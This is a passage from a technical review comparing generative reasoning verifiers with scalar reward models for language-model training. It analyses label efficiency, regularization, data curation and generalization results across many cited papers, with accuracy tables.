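The general labels probably include some for summaries, because Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o remove summarization examples from their general data for one experiment. Unified-Feedback has 1.79 million rows, according to its publisher, LLM Blender, and the paper doesn't give a breakdown by task for its 400,000. If only 1% of those 400,000 concerned summaries, GRAM would have trained on 4,000 summary labels before the 3,000 counted in the comparison.

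A fairer test in the same paper fine-tunes several of its other reward models, including regularized scalar models, on the small task datasets. These models had also trained on the general labels, so those labels can't explain why GRAM adapted better. However, only GRAM had the unlabeled pretraining, so the test doesn't show how much the verdict token contributes.

### What pretraining adds to 5,000 labels

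A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of unlabeled data. Each pretrained model trained on 100,000 unlabeled pairs and then 5,000 labeled pairs of summaries. The paper mentions no general preference labels in this experiment.

| Unlabeled data | Accuracy on summaries (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4 |
| General, including summaries | 71.6 |
| Summaries only | 74.7 |

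Pretraining on data without summaries adds 10.9 points, 60% of the largest gain in the table, so the model seems to learn something about answers in general, not only what summaries look like. The unlabeled summaries behind the best result came from the same collection as the labeled ones, so that result applies to developers who have many answers to their target prompts but few labels.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the baseline is weak. An accuracy of 56.5% is not much better than guessing, and the paper doesn't state whether the baseline has a score head or a verdict token. If it has a score head, the 10.9-point gain includes the effect of changing the output. The paper also doesn't report the untrained judge's accuracy on these summaries, and that judge might exceed 56.5% without any labels.

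General preference labels also seem to help. The model with general pretraining and 5,000 summary labels scored 71.6%, while the model in the adaptation test scored 75.6% with only 3,000 summary labels. The adaptation-test model had trained on the 400,000 general labels, but it also had more unlabeled data, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

Wang and colleagues do not try the same pretraining on a scalar model, but a developer could do so by replacing the output matrix with a score head after the first stage, which changes the network's internal layers. Razin and colleagues' analysis gives a reason to expect some benefit, because what a scalar model learns from one answer carries over to others through its internal representations of them. The benefit from instruction tuning should be the easiest to transfer, since it involves one answer at a time. Practice at writing a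 second answer may help less, because a pointwise scalar model never reads two answers together.

In the closest existing test, Wang and colleagues added an instruction-tuning loss while training scalar models on preferences. The added loss helped their 8B model and hurt their 3B one. A direct test would pretrain generative and scalar models on the same 100,000 pairs and fine-tune them on the same 5,000 labels.

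### Reasoning judges with few labels

The largest reported reductions in labels come from process reward models, which check a solution step by step. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) introduces ThinkPRM, which writes out its check before judging the steps. It was trained on as few as 8,000 step labels, about 1% of those in PRM800K, a large dataset of human step labels. It outperformed discriminative verifiers trained on far more labels.

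A step label is a smaller unit than a preference pair. If a solution has eight steps, 8,000 labels cover only 1,000 solutions. ThinkPRM was also trained on synthetic verification text, which contains much more information than the labels. A verifier with only a score head can't learn from that text in the same way. The result shows that a smaller set of labels combined with synthetic text can replace a large number of labels, but it doesn't show how much of the saving comes from the generative format.

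*GenPRM* (2025) reports a similar result with 23,000 training examples from MATH, a set of competition problems. Its verifier reasons in writing and runs code before judging each step, and the 7B version beat all classification-based verifiers of similar size. The training data include synthetic rationales checked with code, and step labels based on estimates of relative progress. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains step verifiers without reference answers, using extra computation for verification instead. Code and repeated calculation are useful for checking math, but they would help less with a request for advice or a poem.

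Results on more general preferences are less impressive. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models to judge text, images, video and other media. Its reasoning judge learned from 10,000 pairs through reinforcement learning on its verdicts, while its scalar model learned from 317,000. On the seven tasks that both models can judge, with ties excluded, the reasoning judge averages 69.7% and the scalar model 74.5%. The paper doesn't include a scalar model trained on 10,000 pairs, so we can't tell whether the judge learned more from each label.

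Most of the judge's accuracy came from its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 67.4% as an untrained judge. Training on the 10,000 labels added 2.3 points. The scalar model scored 12.3 points higher than its starting model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, which scored 62.1% when prompted to judge.

The number of labels is also a poor guide to their usefulness. Omni-Reward tests whether a model can apply a criterion stated in words, such as a particular user's taste. GPT-4o wrote criteria and labels of this kind for 69,000 of the 317,000 training pairs, and three other models checked them. When Jin and colleagues left these pairs out, the scalar model's accuracy over all nine tasks, with ties included, fell from 65.4% to 58.7%. These pairs, about a fifth of the training data, helped this much because they matched the test.

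### How 80,000 labels became 5,700

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, train a pointwise judge on only about 5,700 pairs, starting from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The judge writes criteria for a prompt before reading any answer, then scores each answer from 0 to 10 against those criteria. It averages 81.1% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench with four answers per prompt.

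The 5,700 pairs are what remained of a public dataset of 80,000 after three rounds of selection:

1. The untrained 4B model judged every pair several times. Hu and colleagues kept about 29,000 pairs that it ranked correctly in at most 60% of the attempts.
2. Qwen3-Max, a stronger model, identified the type of task in each prompt, and they drew a balanced sample of about 12,000 pairs.
3. Qwen3-Max wrote three sets of criteria for each prompt and scored both answers three times under each set. They kept a pair if, under at least one set, every score of the chosen answer was higher than every score of the rejected one.

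The first and third rounds of selection compare scores with the preference labels, so the method used all 80,000 labels. The remaining labels are probably cleaner than average, because Qwen3-Max had to agree with them. A project that starts without labels could collect fewer by labeling only the pairs on which an untrained judge's repeated verdicts disagree. But it would miss the pairs that the judge consistently gets wrong, which the first round keeps.

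Qwen3-Max also wrote about 2,200 examples of criteria and evaluations, which the 4B model trained on before reinforcement learning. This raised the 4B model's average from 72.8% to 76.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 81.1%. Imitating Qwen3-Max therefore accounts for 3.7 of the 8.3 points gained. Qwen3-Max averages 84.5% with the same procedure, so training closed about 70% of the gap between the two models. Hu and colleagues don't train a plain scalar model on the 5,700 pairs, though such a model would also benefit from cleaner labels.

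### Fewer human critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tries to reduce the number of human critiques needed, rather than the number of preference labels. Its reasoning judge earns a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if its main arguments are similar enough to those in a human critique. GPT-5 mini measures the similarity. Of the 164,062 labeled training pairs, only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 have human critiques. For the others, an auxiliary model called MetaRM predicts the bonus from the judge's text. MetaRM keeps training alongside the judge because its predictions would otherwise become less accurate as the judge's writing changes.

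In a smaller experiment on HelpSteer3 alone, human critiques for half of the pairs worked about as well as critiques for all of them. This required MetaRM. When the judge was rewarded only for its verdict on the other half, it did worse than with no critiques, perhaps because the two halves rewarded different behavior. The paper warns that half the critiques may not be enough on unfamiliar data.

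In the full experiment, the bonus raises the 7B judge's average over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports the higher average as 64.8%, but that figure doesn't match the seven scores it lists. Both versions use all 164,062 preference labels, so the gain of 1.9 points (before rounding) shows that critiques help when the number of labels is the same, but doesn't show whether they reduce the number needed.

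### What the label counts leave out

The table lists the supervision that each method used beyond the labels it reports.

| Method | Reported labels | Additional supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, adaptation test | 3,000 | 400,000 general preference labels, unlabeled answers |
| Wang and colleagues, smaller experiment | 5,000 | 100,000 unlabeled pairs |
| *Process Reward Models That Think* | 8,000 step labels | Synthetic verification text |
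| *GenPRM* | 23,000 examples | Synthetic rationales, code execution |
| Jin and colleagues, reasoning judge | 10,000 | No analyses by a larger model |
| Hu and colleagues | 5,700 | Selection from 80,000 labels, filtering and 2,200 examples by Qwen3-Max |
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | 164,062 | 36,255 human critiques, similarity scores by GPT-5 mini |

These additions differ in cost. Unlabeled answers contain no judgment about which answer is better, so using them to save labels is a real gain. Text written by a stronger model is often cheaper than human labels, but it passes on judgments that the stronger model may have learned from human preferences. Relying on it also limits a project if no available model judges the task well. Labels used only to select training pairs cost as much as any others.

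All of these methods also draw on abilities the starting model already had. Those abilities are a legitimate advantage for a developer who wants an accurate judge at low cost, but they should not count as faster learning from labels.

The best-supported claim is that unlabeled answers can replace some task-specific labels. Wang and colleagues' smaller experiment supports it without using judgments from a stronger model, although it covers only one task and has a weak baseline. Their adaptation test also supports the more modest claim that a general reward model needs few labels for a new task. This benefit comes from reusing old labels, and a scalar model might offer it too.

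Jin and colleagues also improved a reasoning judge with a small set of labels and no analyses from a larger model, but only by 2.3 points. None of these papers shows that a generative verifier needs fewer labels than a scalar model to reach the same accuracy when both have the same additional supervision. ThinkPRM comes closest because it outperformed discriminative verifiers, so its advantage in labels can't be explained by lower accuracy. However, that advantage still includes the effect of the synthetic text.

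### How many labels theory predicts

Sun and colleagues prove a bound on how quickly a Bradley-Terry reward model learns the true preference probabilities. Their measure of error is a divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, capped so that a few confident mistakes can't make it infinite. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound shrinks with the number of labels n as

n^(−s/(s + d)), where s = (1 + α)β.

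Here d is the number of dimensions in the representation of an answer, β measures how smoothly the true reward varies across that representation, and α is another regularity constant. Halving the bound takes 2^(1 + d/s) times as many labels. If s is 2, that is 4 times as many labels for 2 dimensions and 64 times as many for 10. The hidden representation of an 8B Llama model has 4,096 dimensions, which gives a factor of 2^2049. Reward models clearly learn from far fewer labels. The bound is a worst case, and real preferences probably depend on a small number of directions in the representation.

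The proof assumes that the representation is known and fixed, that the true reward is a function of it, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. Wang et al. and Hu et al. instead train the language model itself, which changes the representation. The bound still suggests that unlabeled pretraining could save labels by making the reward a smoother function of the representation or by letting it depend on fewer dimensions. This argument applies to scalar models at least as directly as to verdict-token models.

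The theory also suggests that the choice of pairs affects how many labels a model needs. To convert an error in probability into an error in the score gap, Sun and colleagues divide by p(1 − p), where p lies between the true and predicted probabilities. This multiplies the error by 4 at p = 0.5 and by about 100 at p = 0.99, so pairs of answers similar in quality give better estimates of the gap. But people make more mistakes on such pairs. In an example with normally distributed answer values, roughly tripling their spread raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 84.3%. Sun and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the distribution of values, that comparing answers to different prompts increases the typical gap and makes the labels more accurate.

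The theory of learning from written critiques is less developed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes the ideal score of an answer as a weighted sum of qualities such as accuracy and politeness. A critique can reveal weights that a preference label does not determine, but the paper does not derive how many labels this saves.

Suppose one of 16 criteria decides every comparison, and in each new pair half of the criteria not yet ruled out favor each answer. Each error-free label then rules out half of them, so identifying the deciding criterion takes four labels, or one correct critique that names it. If only 75% of labels are correct, each provides at most 0.19 bits of information instead of 1, and reliable identification takes at least about 21 labels. The critique keeps this advantage only if it states the real reason for the preference and the same criterion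 applies to later prompts. The paper stresses that the relevant qualities and their weights change from one comparison to the next, so a critique of a math solution may not reduce the number of labels needed for a request for comfort.

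## Training scalar models to generalize better

Most scalar models in these comparisons follow the simplest recipe: a pretrained language model, a randomly initialized score head, and the Bradley-Terry loss. If that recipe is weak, some of the advantage credited to generative verifiers comes from the poor baseline. Razin and colleagues found that scalar models generalize better than implicit ones under token-level shift, so the score head itself is not a handicap. Researchers have tried to improve the recipe by changing the loss, adding other supervision, and collecting far more preference data. In the one direct test against verdict-token models, a better loss closed about half of the gap on RewardBench at one model size and none of it at the other. More and better data had a larger effect.

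### How a new score head can damage a pretrained model

Training a scalar model changes the network as well as the score head. For a preferred response with representation h⁺ and a rejected one with representation h⁻, a training step pushes h⁺ along u and h⁻ along −u, where u is the score head. The strength of the push is proportional to g, the probability the model gives to the wrong ranking. At the start of training, u is random, so the push is in a direction unrelated to quality. It is also strong, because g is still close to 0.5.

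*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) studies this problem in neural networks generally. It proves that fine-tuning the whole network can lead to worse out-of-distribution performance than training only a new head on frozen features when the pretrained features are good.

Suppose, for example, that a pretrained feature adds up an answer's accuracy and its kindness, and the true score equals this feature. The training answers differ in accuracy, but all are neutral in kindness. If only the head trains, its weight settles at 1, which is also correct for kindness. If everything trains and the head's weight starts at 0.2, gradient descent on the squared error raises both that weight and the feature's response to accuracy. They stop at about 0.79 and 1.26, whose product is 1. The feature's response to kindness is still 1, so kindness gets only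 0.79 of its correct weight in the score. The paper proposes training the head alone first and then the whole network. In this example, the head's weight would reach 1 in the first stage, and nothing else would need to change.

A verdict-token model's pretrained readout should give it some protection, though perhaps not much, given how inaccurate that readout is before training.

### Keeping the language-model head

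Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, protect the representations by making them do their old job as well. Their model keeps the original output matrix beside the new score head, and both read the same hidden representation. The loss is

(1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text loss.

The simplest text loss, which also worked best overall, is −ln σ(β ln π(y⁺ | x)), where π(y⁺ | x) is the probability the model assigns to the chosen answer. By default, β is 0.1 and the text loss's weight, α, is 0.01. If the chosen answer has a log-probability of −100, the text loss is 10 and adds 0.1 to the total loss. This is a mild constraint, since the Bradley-Terry part starts at about 0.69.

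Yang and colleagues derive this loss by assuming an adversary, a policy that maximizes the reward model's score while staying close to a reference model. The best such policy has a known formula, and substituting it turns the adversarial objective into a sum of the Bradley-Terry loss, a DPO loss and a text loss on chosen answers. In the derivation the reward model fully determines the policy, but in practice the policy is a separate output matrix that shares only the hidden representations, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

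The table gives the percent accuracy of Gemma 2B models trained on Unified-Feedback. MT-Bench here means human judgments of chatbots' answers to a fixed set of questions.

| Labels | Training | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Head only | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Plain scalar | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Regularized | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
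| 40,000 | Head only | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Plain scalar | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Regularized | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Head only | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Plain scalar | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Regularized | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

There is little direct evidence of damage. With 8,000 labels, the plain model scores 3.7 points lower than the head-only model on the small HHH-Alignment test set and ties with it on MT-Bench. With more labels, the plain model scores higher on all three tests. But the text loss adds 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment even at 400,000 labels, so it probably does more than prevent early damage. This loss also trains the model on good answers, much like the instruction tuning that accounted for about half the benefit of GRAM's first stage.

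The regularized model also needs fewer labels. Trained on 8,000, it does slightly better on all three tests than the plain model trained on 40,000. It is still a scalar model, and it needs no outside model, critiques or extra data. Yang and colleagues report an even larger reduction in labels on RewardBench with Mistral 7B, where the regularized model scores 78.3% after 40,000 labels and the plain model scores 76.3% after 400,000.

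The RewardBench result needs some caution because much of the gain may come from a formatting cue. At 40,000 labels, regularization adds ten points to the Mistral model's average, and six of them come from the Reasoning category, where accuracy rises from 57.9% to 82.5%. Other small changes to the loss move Reasoning accuracy almost as much. Requiring a larger score gap for strong preferences lowers it to 43.6%, and label smoothing raises it to 79.7%. Such swings are more typical of a model responding to a formatting cue than of a change in its skill at checking math, and RewardBench's math problems are known to contain such a cue.

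The gain persists in a stronger model. Yang and colleagues trained all parameters of Llama 3 8B Instruct on a large public preference dataset and reached 87.0%. Another group's plain scalar model, trained from the same starting model on the same data, scored 84.7%. That is still well above the 74.1% of GRAM's 8B scalar baseline, so the choice of preference data (and perhaps the slightly different starting model) mattered more than the verdict token.

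### A second test on two Llama models

Wang and colleagues included this regularization among GRAM's baselines, along with models in which they froze some of the parameters. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the change from the plain model of the same kind in brackets.

| Starting model | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
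| Llama 8B | Scalar, regularized | 72.7 (+3.4) | 77.4 (+3.3) | 79.7 (+3.7) |
| Llama 8B | Scalar, frozen features | 66.6 (−2.7) | 74.9 (+0.8) | 77.5 (+1.5) |
| Llama 8B | Verdict token, frozen embeddings | 65.4 (−1.4) | 82.6 (+2.6) | 80.1 (−0.2) |
| Llama 3B | Scalar, regularized | 65.6 (−2.7) | 71.2 (−1.6) | 72.4 (−3.7) |
| Llama 3B | Scalar, frozen features | 63.0 (−5.3) | 70.5 (−2.3) | 67.5 (−8.6) |
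| Llama 3B | Verdict token, frozen embeddings | 63.7 (−1.6) | 76.8 (−2.0) | 75.4 (−1.8) |

At 8B, the plain verdict-token model scores 80.0% on RewardBench, 5.9 points above the unregularized scalar model. Regularization, a small change to the scalar model's loss, closes 3.3 of those points and nearly all of the gap on HHH-Alignment. In-distribution, the regularized model scores 5.9 points higher than the verdict-token model.

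For the 3B model, the same change lowers accuracy on every test, including the in-distribution one. The weight on the text loss may explain this. Yang and colleagues call it their most important setting, but Wang and colleagues do not report the value they used. In a version that uses ln π directly, without the σ and β, a weight of 0.001 gave 80.7% on HHH-Alignment after 40,000 labels, and a weight of 0.005 gave 72.4%. The natural choice for this version is 0.001, because dropping β makes the text loss ten times as large, and keeping the default weight of 0.01 would make the constraint ten times too strong.

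Wang and colleagues' frozen results for scalar and verdict-token models are not directly comparable. In the scalar models, they froze the pretrained features and trained only the nonlinear part on top, while in the verdict-token models they froze only the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector, and trained the rest of the network. For the 8B scalar model, training the whole network on 400,000 pairs brought no benefit on RewardBench over freezing the features, as the distortion account would predict. Training the whole network did help the 3B scalar model, so the account fits only one of the two sizes.

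Comparing a regularized scalar model with a plain verdict-token model is also not quite fair, because only the scalar model trains on the text of answers. GRAM's full 8B model also trains on answer text, in its first stage, and scores 85.1% on RewardBench, 7.7 points above the regularized scalar model. However, GRAM also uses label smoothing and an additional pass over the answers.

### Attribute ratings beside preference labels

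To give a scalar model more to learn from than preference labels, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, add a second head that predicts ratings of separate attributes, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. If V is this head and a is the list of an answer's ratings, the loss is

−ln σ(⟨u, h⁺ − h⁻⟩) + ‖Vh − a‖².

The first term uses preference pairs and the second uses rated answers, which can come from a different dataset. Because both heads use the same representation, it has to keep the attributes distinguishable, which makes the score head less likely to rely on a single shortcut. The score head can be used without the other head at test time.

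Under several assumptions, Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that an answer's average predicted attribute rating is at least cr − ε, where r is the answer's score and c and ε are constants. For example, if c is 0.5 and ε is 2, an answer with a score of 5 has an average rating of at least 0.5, and an answer with a score of 3 has an average of at least −0.5. Because this is only a lower bound, the answer with the higher score can still have the lower average rating. If ε is large, the bound is too low to be useful.

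The next table compares RewardBench results for the three kinds of training. The figures for plain and regularized training come from Yang and colleagues, who used a linear score head for the regularized models.

| Starting model | Labels | Plain scalar | Regularized | With attribute ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.5 | 72.8 |
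| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 68.2 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.5 | 79.8 |

Attribute ratings clearly beat the plain recipe, but they lead regularization by at most 1.5 points and are slightly behind it in the third row. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report a lead in that row because they list the regularized model at 76.2%, about two points below the figure in Yang and colleagues' paper, even though they cite that paper as the source of their baselines.

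The ratings are also extra supervision. The runs with 40,000 labels add 20,000 human-rated examples from HelpSteer2, and those with 400,000 add 240,000 answers rated by GPT-4. In a smaller test, both heads learned from UltraFeedback, so the attribute ratings added detail but no new answers. The score head's RewardBench accuracy rose from 52.9% to 56.4%. This gain is hard to interpret because the baseline was barely better than guessing, while the same 3B Llama model scored 72.8% in Wang and colleagues' plain scalar setup.

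Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested transfer by training reward models on one dataset and using them to select or optimize answers to prompts from another. With Gemma 2B, best-of-n selection by the regularized model eventually lowered answer quality, as measured by a larger reward model, while selection by their own model kept raising it. With Mistral 7B, neither the plain nor the regularized model clearly failed, but both improved answers less than their own model did.

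### Separating the answer from the prompt

A scalar model can lower its training loss without using the prompt. Each pair usually contains answers that appear nowhere else in the data, so the model can learn which answer is better regardless of the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues found signs of this in a published 8B reward model (*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, 2025). When they replaced the prompts in its training data with other prompts chosen at random, the gaps between the paired answers' scores stayed centered on their original values.

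They split the gap between two answers into a prompt-free part, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part. The prompt-free part is the number d for which

average over prompts x of σ(gap under x − d) = 1/2.

Subtracting d from the gap should leave no overall preference between the answers when the prompt is unknown. Suppose the gap is 2 under the real prompt and 1 and 0 under two others, all equally likely. Then d is 1, and the real prompt adds the other 1. If the gap were 2 under all three prompts, d would be 2 and the real prompt would add nothing. The left side decreases as d grows, so a binary search can find d without a second reward model.

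The average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to have produced the two answers. This could be a problem for long answers, which are extremely improbable under any prompt but their own. If the real prompt received all the weight, d would equal the whole gap. In practice, the method has to approximate the weights or sample the prompts carefully.

During training, the method updates the model on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and returns the others to the pool for later. To test it, Mao and colleagues built two datasets. In one, the chosen answer is longer in 80% of the pairs, so the model can learn to use length as a shortcut. The other contains adversarial prompts. They report better generalization than standard training on these datasets and gains over strong baselines on commonly used datasets.

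This weakness is not a clear reason to prefer generative verifiers. A model trained to output a verdict token can also reduce its loss without using the prompt, and swapping the prompts would test for this just as easily.

Newer papers pursue the same goal in other ways. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a regularizer that favors answers that match the prompt's intent. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides the representation into factors that should determine the reward and factors that should not, such as length and sycophancy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* targets biases too complex for a simple correlation to capture.

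### Millions of curated pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) improved the training data instead of changing the loss. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. They then trained eight scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the remaining pairs, using only the Bradley-Terry loss.

Human annotators take part only in the first stage of curation. They check pairs with the help of search engines, code execution and language models, but make the final decision themselves. A scalar model is then trained on pairs labeled by language models and checked against the human labels. For each human-labeled pair that the model gets wrong, the pipeline fetches up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair the model gets right, the pipeline fetches fewer as the model's confidence rises, for example three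 at a probability of 0.7. Language models label the fetched pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. Eight rounds produced about 1 million pairs. The second stage covers the remaining data, mainly by keeping labels that the trained reward models agree with and having language models reconsider others.

The table compares two of the scalar models with reasoning judges. A dash marks a missing score, and the DeepSeek-GRM row uses the version in which a scalar model filters the votes.

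| Model | Type | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | Scalar | 90.3 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 78.1 | 78.7 | 72.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | Scalar | 96.4 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | Reasoning | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | – | – |
| RM-R1, 32B | Reasoning | 90.9 | – | – | 69.8 | 83.9 | – |
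| J1, 70B | Reasoning | 93.3 | 66.3 | 72.9 | – | 82.7 | 60.0 |

The 8B scalar model outscores judges three to nine times its size in every comparison, often by around ten points. It leads even on RM-Bench, although scalar models are supposed to be especially prone to judging by style.

Written reasoning still does better on some hard problems. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting averages 86.2% without training as a judge, compared with 80.0% for the 8B scalar model. The scalar model is better on knowledge questions (76.6% to 67.5%) and slightly better on math, but it trails by 14 points on reasoning puzzles and 21 points on code.

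Curating the pairs also contributed to these results. In an experiment with an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the initial model. About 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million in that version, were enough for an 8B model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters. Human filtering raised the average score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. Annotators improved the model by 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol with search and other tools, but by only 0.4 when they saw just the conversation and the two answers.

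Several groups have published variants of a 27B Gemma reward model with a modified loss or design, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that none beat the original on average over the newer benchmarks. They add that raising a RewardBench score beyond about 80% often doesn't improve results on other tests. Most of the evidence for the remedies above comes from RewardBench, so it may overstate their value.

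### Forum votes as preference labels

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided paid annotation by using votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained scalar models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million such pairs.

Whether more data helped depended on the test and the size of the model:

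- On adversarial tests, where the worse answer looks good but contains an error or misses the question, the loss fell steadily for all sizes.
- On tests with checkable answers, the 72B model improved throughout. The 7B model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the 1.5B model did not learn to generalize on any of them.
- On subjective preferences, no model showed a lasting improvement.

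Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute part of the last result to style. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, but many of the subjective labels reward those features. Very early in training, a model was right on 82% of the in-distribution pairs in which the longer answer was preferred and on only 57% of the rest. Accuracy on the pairs favoring the longer answer then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the rest rose slowly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The scalar model learned early to prefer longer answers and needed millions of pairs to learn when that preference is wrong.

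In a small experiment on domain shift, Wang, Lin and colleagues trained a 7B model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources and tested it on general preferences. Pairs from all of StackExchange gave 84.4% on RewardBench, and pairs from its mathematics site alone gave 83.3%. On a test of human preferences between chatbots, the two scored 62.8% and 62.9%. A scalar model trained only on math questions can therefore transfer well to other subjects. Razin and colleagues' math-trained scalar models did no better than guessing on general prompts, but they were trained on only 1,000 pairs, which contrasted right solutions with wrong ones. Forum votes also reflect clarity and helpfulness, which matter outside math. The choice of source also made a large difference in Wang, Lin and colleagues' experiment, where the same number of pairs gave 77.0% on RewardBench when they came from Reddit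 and 69.0% when they came from Quora.

WorldPM can also be a starting point for further training. The table shows the paper's style-corrected accuracy, averaged over its 18 reward model tests.

| Fine-tuning data | Labels | 7B, without WorldPM | 7B, with WorldPM | 72B, without WorldPM | 72B, with WorldPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
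| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.3 |

The gain is largest for the smallest dataset. With WorldPM and 7,000 labels from HelpSteer2, the 7B model performs almost as well as the ordinary one does with 800,000 labels. This apparent hundredfold saving has the same flaws as GRAM's thirtyfold one, because it doesn't count the 15 million votes used to train WorldPM, and HelpSteer2's carefully checked labels are probably more useful than the average label in the larger set. But the result shows that a scalar model can reuse old preference data for a new task about as well as GRAM does.

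### Generalization bought with labels

Defenders of generative verifiers can argue that these scalar models generalize well because they were trained on many more labels. GRAM scored 85.1% on RewardBench after training on 400,000 preference pairs, while the smallest Skywork model scored 85.2% after training on 26 million. Defenders who argue this must concede that a model with a score head can transfer well, but they can still claim that generative verifiers need fewer labels to do so.

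Liu, Zeng and colleagues drew on more than 40 public sources, so few benchmark prompts are likely to be very different from everything in their training data. Their results show that a developer can get accurate scalar scores on a wide range of prompts, partly by using training data broad enough to make more of those prompts familiar. The results don't show how well a scalar model transfers from narrow data, which is where Mahan and colleagues saw it fail. The math-only forum model is better evidence on that point, although 800,000 pairs is still a lot of data.

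The second half needs more support. The two models that score about 85% differ greatly in size (8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters), so comparing their label counts does not isolate the effect of output format. The larger reasoning judges also use fewer labels, but they rely on more parameters, more computation and abilities from earlier training. Scalar models can be trained with fewer labels too. For example, Yang and colleagues' text loss reduced the number needed fivefold. Skywork's approach does not require all 26 million pairs, since 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model.

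Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained only scalar models on their curated data. Training a verdict-token model from the same Llama 8B, first on the same 290,000 pairs and then on all 26 million, would test whether the generative format still matters when the data are good. If its lead over the scalar model shrank as pairs were added, the generative format would mainly be a substitute for more labels.

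## Comparisons on unseen prompts, languages and preferences

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trained scalar models and reasoning judges on up to 40,000 human-labeled preference pairs. This is the closest existing test of both kinds of reward model on the same carefully collected data. The reasoning judges did better on new prompts, but their lead came from math and code, and the two kinds of reward model started from different language models. Most other comparisons control for even fewer differences, and which kind does better depends on the type of distribution shift.

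### New prompts with the same labels

The pairs cover general requests, science, code, and conversations in 13 languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair. The scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Training a reasoning judge from that model failed, so Wang, Zeng and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B for the judge instead, a smaller related model already trained to reason before answering. The table gives accuracies in percent. HelpSteer2 is an earlier dataset by the same group.

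| Training pairs | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, one analysis | RM-Bench, 32 votes | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, one analysis | JudgeBench, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | 78.5 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| English only | 79.9 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 77.1 |
| Other languages only | 82.4 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 69.4 | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.3 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 75.7 |

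The paper compares the best scalar scores (82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench) with the best single-analysis scores (84.2% and 75.1%), but the two scores in each pair come from different models. When trained on the same data, single-analysis models score 1.8 to 4.4 points higher than scalar models on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, the difference ranges from a slight loss to a gain of 6.2 points.

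On RM-Bench, the judges gain 8 to 17 points in math and 5 to 10 in code. In chat and safety they never lead by more than 0.1 points, and with the pairs in other languages they trail by 9 points in chat. This pattern could come from the written reasoning or from a starting model already trained to reason. The paper doesn't report results for a scalar model trained from the same Nemotron model, which would help separate the two explanations.

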